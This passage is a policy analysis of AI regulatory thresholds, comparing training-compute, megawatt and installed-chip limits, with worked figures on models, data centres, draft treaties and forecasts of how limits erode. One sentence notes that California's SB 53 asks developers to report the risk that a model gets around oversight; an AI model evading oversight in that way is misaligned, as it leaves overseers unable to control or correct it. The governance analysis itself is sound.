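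Heim and Koessler preferred the narrowest count for practical reasons. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was about 14%. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and with a broader measure each would have to redo the count. Their advice was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and might soon exceed the compute used for pre-training. If the developer in the example used as much compute on reasoning as on pre-training, a pre-training count would miss half the arithmetic done on the model.

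Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. That wording probably leaves out a start-up that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly. But both laws also count the original run towards the model's total, so a lawyer could argue that the start-up is covered.

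### Where compute and capability come apart

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises an early critique of these thresholds by Sara Hooker, who led the AI company's research arm. Cohere sells models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. The summary argues that training compute lacks the clear, well-evidenced relationship to risk that makes thresholds work in medicine and aviation, where low birth weight or a nearby obstacle reliably signals danger. Better data and model designs, and improvements made after training, can all raise capability without much more compute. How much harm a model does also depends on the setting in which people use it.

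Cohere's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for a compute limit, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The objection still holds, but it is weaker, because Falcon used about five times as much compute as Llama rather than twenty times. Falcon did worse partly because training methods improved between the two releases.

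Epoch AI's objections are more damaging because they concern how leading developers now build models. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since found several other ways to use compute to make models more capable.

The clearest example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute. It scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, against 50%. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. A simple sum counts FLOP from pre-training and from reasoning training equally, so the two models' totals would be close.

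Distillation also hides compute. It trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and current rules typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That ratio won't necessarily hold for every large model, but if it held for Grok 4, a student would need about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below California's threshold but above the EU's.

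Another gap is the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. This can be a lot of compute, and Epoch AI says current rules leave it out entirely. That is probably right for the state laws, but the AI Act's wording about activities that enhance a model seems broad enough to include it. Synthetic data is a smaller problem under the Act, which mentions it by name. It made up about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on such data.

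Training compute, however broadly it is counted, excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Part of o1's improvement came from thinking longer about each question. Users can get a similar effect by asking the same question many times and choosing the best answer, and tools such as web search or code execution improve results further. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and use more computation to run it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* acknowledges that this can produce an equally capable system with less training compute.

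Epoch AI argues that periodically updating the compute threshold could account for better pre-training methods, but not for a training process whose parts keep changing and in which nobody understands the effect of each part well.

### From a filter to a ban

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify models worth examining. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer evaluates it, and the results determine what safeguards it needs. If the model proves harmless, the regulator can drop the extra requirements.

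A good defence of the existing laws is that a compute limit only needs to work as a filter, so it has to put most of the dangerous models above the line but doesn't have to rank them correctly. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute, and accepts that compute could still identify models for scrutiny. Distillation also weakens the filter less than it might seem, because a strong student model needs a strong teacher, and the teacher will usually have crossed the line and been evaluated first.

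A training-compute threshold misses some small, specialised models. Researchers who used MegaSyn, a drug-design model, to look for poisons found tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. No plausible general threshold would catch a model like that, so it needs separate rules. California's legislators acknowledged a similar gap in SB 53, finding that models less advanced than the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

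The existing laws place little burden on the developer of a harmless model that exceeds 10^26 FLOP. After spending about $70 million on the training run, the developer has to write some reports, evaluate the model and perhaps pay for an audit.

A ban removes the second stage, evaluation, because nobody can evaluate a model that does not exist. A developer whose model would have been harmless therefore cannot prove it. At least 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Under the AI Act, the providers of those on the European market must give the Commission evaluations and reports. A worldwide ban at the same threshold, adopted early enough, would have prevented all 33, including any that evaluation would have cleared.

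The filter argument therefore does not extend to a ban. Heim and Koessler's principle is that cruder measures of risk should go with "less costly and less definitive requirements", and a ban is among the most costly and definitive requirements. They do, however, accept precautionary measures based on compute alone if the developer can later have them removed, and they think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, which affect only a few rich companies.

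A drafter could set a high ceiling on training compute and allow exceptions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals that would exempt runs with strong evidence of safety or an international consortium working on AI safety. An exception for safe runs makes the ban more like a licence, but the developer would have to make its case from smaller models. Scaling laws would help it predict the large model's loss, but not a sudden new ability like GPT-3's arithmetic.

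Supporters of an outright ban can instead argue that evaluating a finished model may come too late, because a model could be dangerous during training or while only its developer is using it. The concern is plausible, and SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. On this view, it is worth losing some harmless models to avoid building dangerous ones just to identify them. Training compute then has a major advantage over capability tests because the developer knows it before training begins.

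But this argument works only if the limit holds capability down, so the objections about distillation and answering time are much stronger here than against a filter. A developer would gain far more by avoiding a ban than by avoiding a duty to publish reports, and would put its money into whatever the rule did not count. With a ban at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could still use Grok 4 or any other existing model above the line as a teacher, train one student after another below the line, and let each spend longer on its answers. The EU's broader count would make this harder by including synthetic data, but it would not limit answering time.

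The state laws' definition would also cause a problem if a legislature turned it into a ban without changing it, because it adds the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original run. A fine-tuned version of Grok 4 would therefore itself be a model above 10^26 FLOP. Read literally, the ban would stop the developer from fine-tuning the model to fix a safety fault but let the developer keep selling the faulty version.

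## The case for limiting installed computing capacity, or for combining limits

A third kind of limit applies to the chips in a data centre, measured by their number or by the total speed they could reach. It covers equipment in a known place, as a megawatt limit does. Because it measures computing, as a training-compute limit does, it exempts a company that only stores files. Unlike a training-compute limit, it also covers running models. It would rank Abilene above New Carlisle, whereas a megawatt limit would not.

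A revoked US order, a draft treaty and a book-length essay each describe in detail a limit on installed computing capacity, and each pairs it with a limit on training compute. None forbids a company to own a large cluster (a group of chips joined by a fast network), but the owner must report it, accept inspectors or get permission to keep computing.

### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

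President Biden's order had a test for computing clusters as well as its better-known threshold of 10^26 operations for models. The test covered clusters in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had.

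In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a revised test in the Federal Register (2024). It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. It also excluded the gain from sparsity and counted a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. The department thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. President Trump revoked the order before the department issued a final rule.

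To convert the cluster test into megawatts, the earlier formula can be turned round. Utilisation and time drop out, because the test uses theoretical maximum speed:

facility power = (speed limit / peak chip speed) × power per chip × PUE

Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100s, which need 177 MW at 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.25. About 80 racks of Rubin chips reach the same speed with 8-bit arithmetic, and they need 25 MW at the same PUE if each rack draws the 250 kW assumed earlier.

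Part of that drop comes from the change in number format. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, explains that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is therefore only 1.6 times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, and reaches about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip for 4-bit training.

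| Power needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 177 MW | 109 MW |
| 8-bit | 88 MW | 25 MW |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 12 MW |

In 8-bit arithmetic, the same computing limit corresponds to 88 MW of H100s or 25 MW of Rubin chips. If a drafter in 2023 had written the limit as 88 MW, a site below it could now hold three and a half times the computing capacity of the order's limit. Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, has about 29 times the capacity of the order's limit.

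### A very low limit in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at every cognitive task. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent this, which the United States and China would lead.

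The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European figure, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. It would have banned the openly documented Marin run, which used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

The draft's cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Larger clusters must be in facilities that the government has declared, where inspectors can monitor them. Private owners can keep the chips and continue running existing models. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links between the machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to share work. Two standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are exactly at the limit, and a third would put them over it.

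A cluster also exceeds the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory between them, the amount in 16 H100s. Seventeen 80 GB A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, would exceed this memory limit with only a third of the permitted speed. Scher and colleagues added this test to make it harder to spread a secret training run over many small clusters.

They chose 16 mainly because of how long a prohibited run would take. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small run without approval, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow. The order's cluster test did not make runs above its model threshold impractical in this way. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

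The limit also had to be high enough not to affect ordinary people, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would have covered smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

Sixteen H100s need about 28 kW, including cooling. A power limit that low would cover most supermarkets, but an equivalent chip limit would not, because supermarkets don't own AI chips. This advantage matters to anyone who wants to restrict small AI projects, but it matters little to a sponsor worried about the grid.

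The draft treaty combines hardware limits with a ban on research that would make training more efficient. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that training compute tracks capability reasonably well, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", so a country that copied the numerical limits without the research ban would get a weaker rule.

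### A cap on training and a cap on speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposes much higher limits. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s.

The second figure is the same as the one in Biden's order, but it limits how fast any one system can run, not how large a data center can be. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the speed as the computation that goes into each new output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. The owner of Colossus 2 could stay within the cap by dividing the site among 30 separate systems.

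Aguirre's limit on installed chips is lower. Any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. One Rubin rack already exceeds that speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster just below the limit, at 40% utilisation, would take about 80 years to reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP, so nobody could break the cap on hardware that doesn't need permission. Companies would also have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

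The proposal largely meets the objections about distillation and answering time, because a student model's total includes the training of its teacher, and an output's total includes the computation used to produce it. Discarded trial models do not count.

Aguirre prefers to regulate hardware because software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. He wants the caps to be fixed numbers because a prohibition should be as clear as possible. But he writes that unless the caps were quite low, they would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, so he adds strict legal liability and a licensing system.

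The 10^27 cap was above the training compute of every known model when he proposed it. If training compute has kept growing at its usual pace since then, the cap would now prohibit models that companies have already built.

### Joining two tests with "or" or "and"

Legislators who write a law with two tests have to specify whether it covers projects that meet either test or only those that meet both. The first option covers more projects than either test would alone, and the second covers fewer.

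Suppose a law uses New York's limit of 50 MW and the order's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, measured in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. A developer builds a 60 MW site with about 34,000 H100s, the most it can hold. Their total speed is 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the site exceeds the power limit but not the computing limit. The law covers the site from its first permit application if exceeding either limit is enough, but exempts it if a site must exceed both.

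A few years later the owner replaces the H100s with Rubin racks, assuming the cooling system can handle them. The power stays at 60 MW, but the computing speed rises to 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The site now meets both tests, although nobody has applied to build anything.

| Site | Above 50 MW | Above 10^20 FLOP/s | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW of H100s | Yes | No | Covered | Exempt |
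| The same site with Rubin chips | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| 30 MW of Rubin chips | No | Yes | Covered | Exempt |
| 200 MW cloud site with no AI chips | Yes | No | Covered | Exempt |

If the power limit were 20 MW instead of 50 MW, a rule covering sites that exceed either limit would, for now, cover no additional sites because of its computing test. A site using Rubin chips needs about 25 MW to reach 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so it would already be over the power limit. Drafters should check for such overlap before adding a second test.

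Executive Order 14110 combined model and cluster limits in two ways. Either a large model or a large cluster was enough to require a report to the government. The section on foreign customers of American cloud companies required both when defining which models could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a model met that definition only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A customer could have avoided the definition by using a slightly smaller cluster. At 40% utilisation, a cluster capable of 9 × 10^19 operations per second would have completed 10^26 operations in 32 days.

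The main weakness of a "both" rule is that the owner can escape it by failing just one test, and can pick the cheapest one to fail. Under an "either" rule, the owner has to stay below every limit. This difference matters most for a ban, because the owner has more to gain by escaping it. But a ban also does the most damage when it covers a harmless project, and an "either" rule covers more of those. For this reason, S. 4214 covers a site above 20 MW only if it also meets a rack-density or cooling test.

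In a law aimed at AI, a megawatt limit combines poorly with a limit on installed computing capacity. A law that covered sites exceeding either limit would include the cloud site that the chip count had exempted, while one that covered only sites exceeding both would exempt the 30 MW site full of Rubin chips. A training-compute limit is a better addition because it restricts the total computation used in training, while the capacity limit restricts the rate of computation. Scher and colleagues and Aguirre both apply these two limits independently, so complying with one does not excuse a developer from breaking the other.

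### Agreeing on what a chip counts for

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so a limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless the law specifies a precision. Neither Biden's order nor the Commerce Department's revision did. The owner of 100 MW of H100s would have been above the threshold if speed were measured in 8-bit arithmetic, but below it in 16-bit.

Even careful writers mix the formats. Aguirre says that 10^18 FLOP/s is very roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 Blackwell B200s, but a B200 is not ten times as fast as an H100 in any format that both support. His H100 figure fits 16-bit arithmetic, while his B200 figure seems to be for 4-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limit would be about 400 B200s.

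One remedy is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operand. The result, called total processing performance, is about 15,800 for an H100 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles the speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same measure to separate AI chips from other processors, setting the minimum for an AI chip at 4,000.

This result doesn't hold for Rubin, because NVIDIA improved some formats more than others. Rubin scores about 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and 140,000 in 8-bit, or four and nearly nine H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft defines the unit by 16-bit speed "or" by total processing performance, so an owner could argue for keeping three Rubin chips unmonitored where an inspector would allow one. The draft could fix this by using whichever figure is higher, as it already does when counting training FLOP. The 8-bit comparison in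 Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* is easier to apply, but it will understate the performance of chips designed mainly for 4-bit arithmetic.

Arithmetic speed is also a poorer measure of capacity for running models than for training them, because a chip that is answering questions often waits for data from memory. Rubin has nearly nine times the H100's 8-bit speed but only 6.6 times its memory bandwidth. On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of capacity to run models (inference capacity) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A legislature mainly concerned with running models might eventually want such a measure, though it would be harder to write into a statute than peak speed.

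### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to move than buildings, but how much this matters depends on the limit. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a van can carry, while 100,000 need another site with a connection of about 175 MW. At the order's threshold, moving the chips would mostly mean moving them to another large data centre.

The problem is serious at MIRI's threshold, so the draft treaty has strict rules. Governments would keep a register of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

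Aguirre proposes that the chips report their own location. A station sends a chip a message, the chip signs and returns it, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. He believes that current chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident, citing an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable government. Until then, they would gather the chips in monitored buildings. Their caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, but a national law aimed at companies could probably start with weaker mechanisms.

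The more ordinary difficulty is that permit offices don't keep inventories of chips, and developers may not have chosen their chips when they apply for a permit. Governments tend to use megawatts at this stage, even when they want to help data centres. For example, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes the data centres that qualify for federal support as those needing more than 100 MW of new load.

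A high limit keeps the inventory short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips could fill about 300 clusters at the order's threshold, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, but nearly a million at MIRI's. The stock has since grown quickly. Shipments of the Google chips that Broadcom helps make reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

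Sales records show how many chips exist but not which building they are in. Large sites leave other clues to their location. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A national regulator has an easier job because it can require owners to declare their chips and penalise those who don't.

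It could also require every applicant above a certain power capacity, such as 10 MW, to declare the chips it planned to install. The regulator would assume that a site with undeclared chips held the fastest ones on sale. On the 8-bit figures above, this would put any such site of 25 MW or more over 10^20 FLOP/s, but an owner with slower chips could show the invoices to prove it. The owner would have to file again whenever the chips changed, since a new generation can more than triple a site's speed without changing its power capacity.

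## How each limit weakens as chips and algorithms improve

A fixed limit can go wrong in two ways as technology improves. Developers can build more capable models without exceeding it, so it becomes less effective each year at holding back dangerous models. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed the limit, and a rule written for a few rich companies ends up covering many ordinary ones. A legislature would have to lower the limit to address the first problem and raise it to address the second, so it has to decide which matters more before it can update the limit.

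A megawatt limit is worse on the first problem, because better chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. A training-compute limit is worse on the second problem. Better chips can even move projects below a megawatt limit, since a developer who needs a fixed amount of computing needs fewer megawatts each year.

None of this matters to a sponsor who only wants to protect the grid.

### What a fixed limit allows after three years

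Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one, 10^25 FLOP with the new method achieves as much as 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old. Researchers call this adjusted figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

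Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, and hardware efficiency, the FLOP a chip performs per joule of electricity, grows by a factor *h*. Under a training-compute limit, the largest legal run always has the same number of FLOP, so after *t* years

effective compute allowed = starting value × a^t

An installed-capacity limit gives the same result. It fixes the total speed of the chips, so a run of a given length still performs the same number of FLOP. Under a megawatt limit, a run of a given length uses the same energy, but each joule buys more arithmetic:

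effective compute allowed = starting value × (h × a)^t

If, for illustration, h = 1.4 and a = 3, then after three years a megawatt limit allows (1.4 × 3)^3, or 74 times as much effective compute as at the start, and the other two limits allow 3^3, or 27 times. Better hardware accounts for the whole difference, a factor of 2.7. To hold raw training compute constant, a legislature would have to lower a 20 MW limit to about 7.3 MW over those three years.

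Offsetting the algorithmic gains as well would take much larger cuts. The 20 MW limit would have to fall to 0.27 MW, far below the 1 MW minimum for a data centre in New York's bill. The European limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23, about half of what Llama-3 8B used in 2024. Algorithmic progress weakens all three limits, and in the example it is a larger problem than better chips.

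The formula assumes that run length, utilisation and PUE stay the same. Better cooling would loosen a megawatt limit a little further, but only up to a point, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Better utilisation would loosen both the megawatt and the installed-capacity limits, but not a training-compute limit, which counts the operations the chips actually perform.

### How fast chips improve

NVIDIA's H100 reached full production in September 2022, about 3.7 years before Rubin. On the figures used earlier, a megawatt of Rubin chips does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a megawatt of H100s. That is growth by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the illustrative value of *h* is reasonable for 8-bit training.

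The gain in 16-bit arithmetic was only 1.6-fold, or a factor of 1.14 a year. A developer who switches from 16-bit arithmetic on H100s to 8-bit on Rubin gets about a sevenfold gain, or a factor of 1.7 a year. Part of that gain comes from the format change and will not recur at every upgrade. All three estimates depend on the assumed 250 kW per Rubin rack.

The largest sites have improved more slowly than the newest chips. A site full of H100s has about 710 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Abilene has about 1,240, Colossus 2 about 1,180 and New Carlisle about 790. Abilene, the most efficient of the three, is only 1.7 times as efficient as the H100 site, a gain of roughly 15% a year over the four years to late 2026. The owners of these sites bought most of their chips before Rubin was available. The newest chips matter more for a limit on new construction, because a developer can design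 a site around them.

It is easy to confuse *h* with growth in computing per chip. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which chip efficiency grows by a factor of 1.65 a year, but it multiplies that figure by growth in the number of chips, so the figure measures computing per chip. A Rubin chip has nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but, on the same assumption about racks, needs about two and a half times the power. Lowering a megawatt limit in step with speed per chip would therefore cut it much too fast.

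### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have to estimate *a*, usually by comparing the performance and training compute of many models from different years to find how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. A study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduces one such dataset from Epoch AI, with the loss, training compute and publication date of 231 language models. An *a* of 3 would mean that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every seven and a half months.

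Models from the same year differ so much that the trend is hard to see. Epoch AI tested how well it could infer a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Among models released in 2024, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10^25. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, not much less than a year of progress at a = 3.

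Estimates based on loss also miss some progress, because much recent improvement comes from training after the model has learned to predict text. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such enhancements improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for future enhancements. If all algorithmic progress ran at a = 3, a tenfold margin would last about two years.

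It is unclear whether *a* is the same for small and large training runs. Erben and colleagues think the trend probably holds at every size, because developers can apply more efficient techniques to any model. But a technique can work at every size and still save more on a large run than on a small one. In that case, *a* would be lower near MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP than among the leading developers. If *a* were 1.5 near that limit, the effective compute the limit allowed would grow 3.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. A very strict limit would then need much less updating than a permissive one.

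The cleanest experiment for settling this is an ablation study, in which researchers train the same model with and without a given technique. Erben and colleagues call such studies "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of the leading models, and ask whether regulators could pay for some targeted ones. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even a correct average for *a* could be badly wrong in any one year.

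The next table therefore uses a wide range of values for *a*. The lowest and highest show how sensitive the result is to *a* and are not estimates.

| Effective compute allowed after three years, as a multiple of the start | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 5 | 20 MW limit needed to hold raw compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute or installed-capacity limit | 3.4 | 27 | 125 | – |
| Megawatt limit, h = 1.14 | 5 | 40 | 185 | 13.5 MW |
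| Megawatt limit, h = 1.4 | 9 | 74 | 343 | 7.3 MW |
| Megawatt limit, h = 1.7 | 17 | 133 | 614 | 4.1 MW |

The megawatt limit loosens more than the training-compute limit in every column, but the uncertainty about *a* is much larger than the gap between the two limits. With a = 5, a training-compute limit would loosen more than a megawatt limit would with a = 3 and h = 1.4.

A regulator may not need to offset all of this progress. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper bound on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may learn to cope with a given capability, for instance if the models help defenders more than they help hackers. They don't claim to know whether it will.

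### More models above the line

Cheaper computing lets more developers train a model with 10^25 FLOP, though, as Heim and Koessler point out, it does not make that model more dangerous. Such a run costs about $7 million in chip time, based on the earlier figures. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $2.5 million three years later, which many more start-ups could afford.

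Some installed-capacity limits already have this problem. Two Rubin chips are enough to exceed MIRI's cluster limit when compared in 8-bit arithmetic. The number of sites above a megawatt limit also rises, but because developers keep buying more electricity. New York's queue shows how quickly that can happen.

The best public count of models above a training-compute limit comes from Epoch AI, which had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Its staff searched benchmark leaderboards, the most-downloaded open models and releases from companies known to have enough chips. Where developers had published enough detail, they calculated the compute from that. Otherwise they inferred it from benchmark scores or, for video models, from how good the output looked and how many chips the company had. Epoch AI grades only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It listed another 22 models that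 were probably below the line but might have been above it, so the true number could have been as high as 55, or higher if Epoch AI missed some models.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the largest training run of each future year by multiplying the money invested in the cluster by the computing that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. The forecast then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold. Epoch AI lowered its investment figures for the median and high scenarios after finding that the original figures implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

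Kumar and Manning start with total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017–2023, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of training compute in a typical recent year.

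| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures come from separate scenarios for investment and competition, while Kumar and Manning's are the ends of a 90% confidence interval. The forecasts agree fairly well: if Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. Of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 counted as notable.

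It is too early to say how accurate the forecasts are. Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Its mid-2025 list had two models estimated to be above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 became the third in July. Several later models probably exceeded it too, but they have no published compute figures.

Kumar and Manning's low projection of 103 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 looks easy to reach. The first such model on Epoch AI's list is GPT-4, from March 2023, and developers added about 14 a year from then to mid-2025. Reaching 103 would take 20 a year, and reaching the median projection of 165 would take 38. Erben and colleagues were far less sure about the near term. Across their projections for dates up to August 2026, the uncertainty range was 25 to 2,007 models.

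The number of models a regulator has to oversee may differ from the forecasts. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Act would not apply to a model available only in China, and might not apply to video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model might add to the total.

### Ways of updating a limit

A legislature could write a falling schedule into a megawatt limit. With *h* = 1.4, a 20 MW limit would fall to 14.3 MW after one year, 10.2 after two and 7.3 after three. Developers would know the limits in advance, and no official would have to make a decision. But chips improve in jumps, when a new generation comes out, and the legislature would have to guess *h* several years in advance. If it assumed 1.4 and the true figure was 1.7, the limit would allow 1.8 times the intended raw compute after three years. If the true figure was 1.14, it would allow about half the intended amount.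 A schedule also wouldn't restrict new chips in old buildings unless the law covered upgrades.

An installed-capacity limit doesn't need the schedule, because it counts the faster chips directly. A sponsor who wants to restrain AI would probably do better with this kind of limit than by trying to predict hardware progress.

A legislature could tie the training-compute threshold to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of it. This would handle the growing number of models well, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. That forecast is in line with the view of Erben and colleagues, who think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

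Under a relative threshold, models drop out of the rule without becoming any safer. When Grok-3 appeared, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI's list has compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and 19 of those would have fallen below the new threshold, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a rival's training run could move the threshold while their own was under way. Erben and colleagues add that a leading company might choose what to disclose, and when, to shift the threshold.

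The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Given the uncertainty in the Grok 4 estimate, a tenth of that run's compute could be anywhere from under 2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A law that used this method would also have to make reporting compulsory.

A limit set relative to the largest training run makes little sense for a ban. If everyone obeyed it, the largest run would never grow, so the limit would in effect be fixed. If a company abroad or a lawbreaker trained a bigger model, the limit would rise for everyone else.

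Expiry dates are simpler, and the New York and Maine bills both have them. Over the one year of New York's permit halt, a megawatt limit at h = 1.4 loosens by 40% in raw compute, which is hardly worth correcting. The moratorium in S. 4214 has no end date, so its 20 MW limit is much more exposed to this loosening. The drawback of an expiry date is that the limit stops applying if legislators can't agree, whereas a fixed limit would only become outdated.

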